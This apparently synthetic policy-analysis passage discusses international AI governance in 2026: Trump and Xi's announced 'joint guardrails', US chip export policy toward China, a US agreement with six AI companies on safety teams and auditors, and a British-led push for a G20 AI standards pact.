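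Trump also announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what they would cover or when the two countries would negotiate them. He had just declared at the Shenzhen summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A channel for warning each other about accidents is a modest step towards the mutual warning described in the War on the Rocks article, but the agreement proposed there would also require each side to declare its large training runs.

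The United States still takes a tiered approach to chip sales to China. Trump said he wanted to sell China only older chips and would accept selling none, but added that China would then make its own. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200 and said China was probably many years behind in making its own chips. The Commerce Department has also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in data centres abroad.

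At home, the Trump administration has relied on its agreement with six American companies. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* reports that they have promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to agree on minimum standards for technical controls by 31 January 2027. The agreement gives foreign governments no right to inspect anything. Some members of Congress want much more, including Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative who has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

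Most of the states that would only serve models would be countries without frontier companies, which have less influence over a treaty. Britain, whose leading AI laboratory belongs to Google, is trying to organise the others. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 to agree a "pact" on common AI standards at a summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to a Politico report summarised by the Greek site Enikos. A senior figure familiar with the talks called the approach almost a "coalition of the willing", and another said success would be a huge victory for middle powers. Burnham would still need American and Chinese approval, and few people know what the pact would contain.

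These countries' access to serving capacity also depends on US policy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he does this, countries without AI companies would have to use American models hosted in the United States, turn to Chinese providers, or buy enough chips to run open-weight models themselves.
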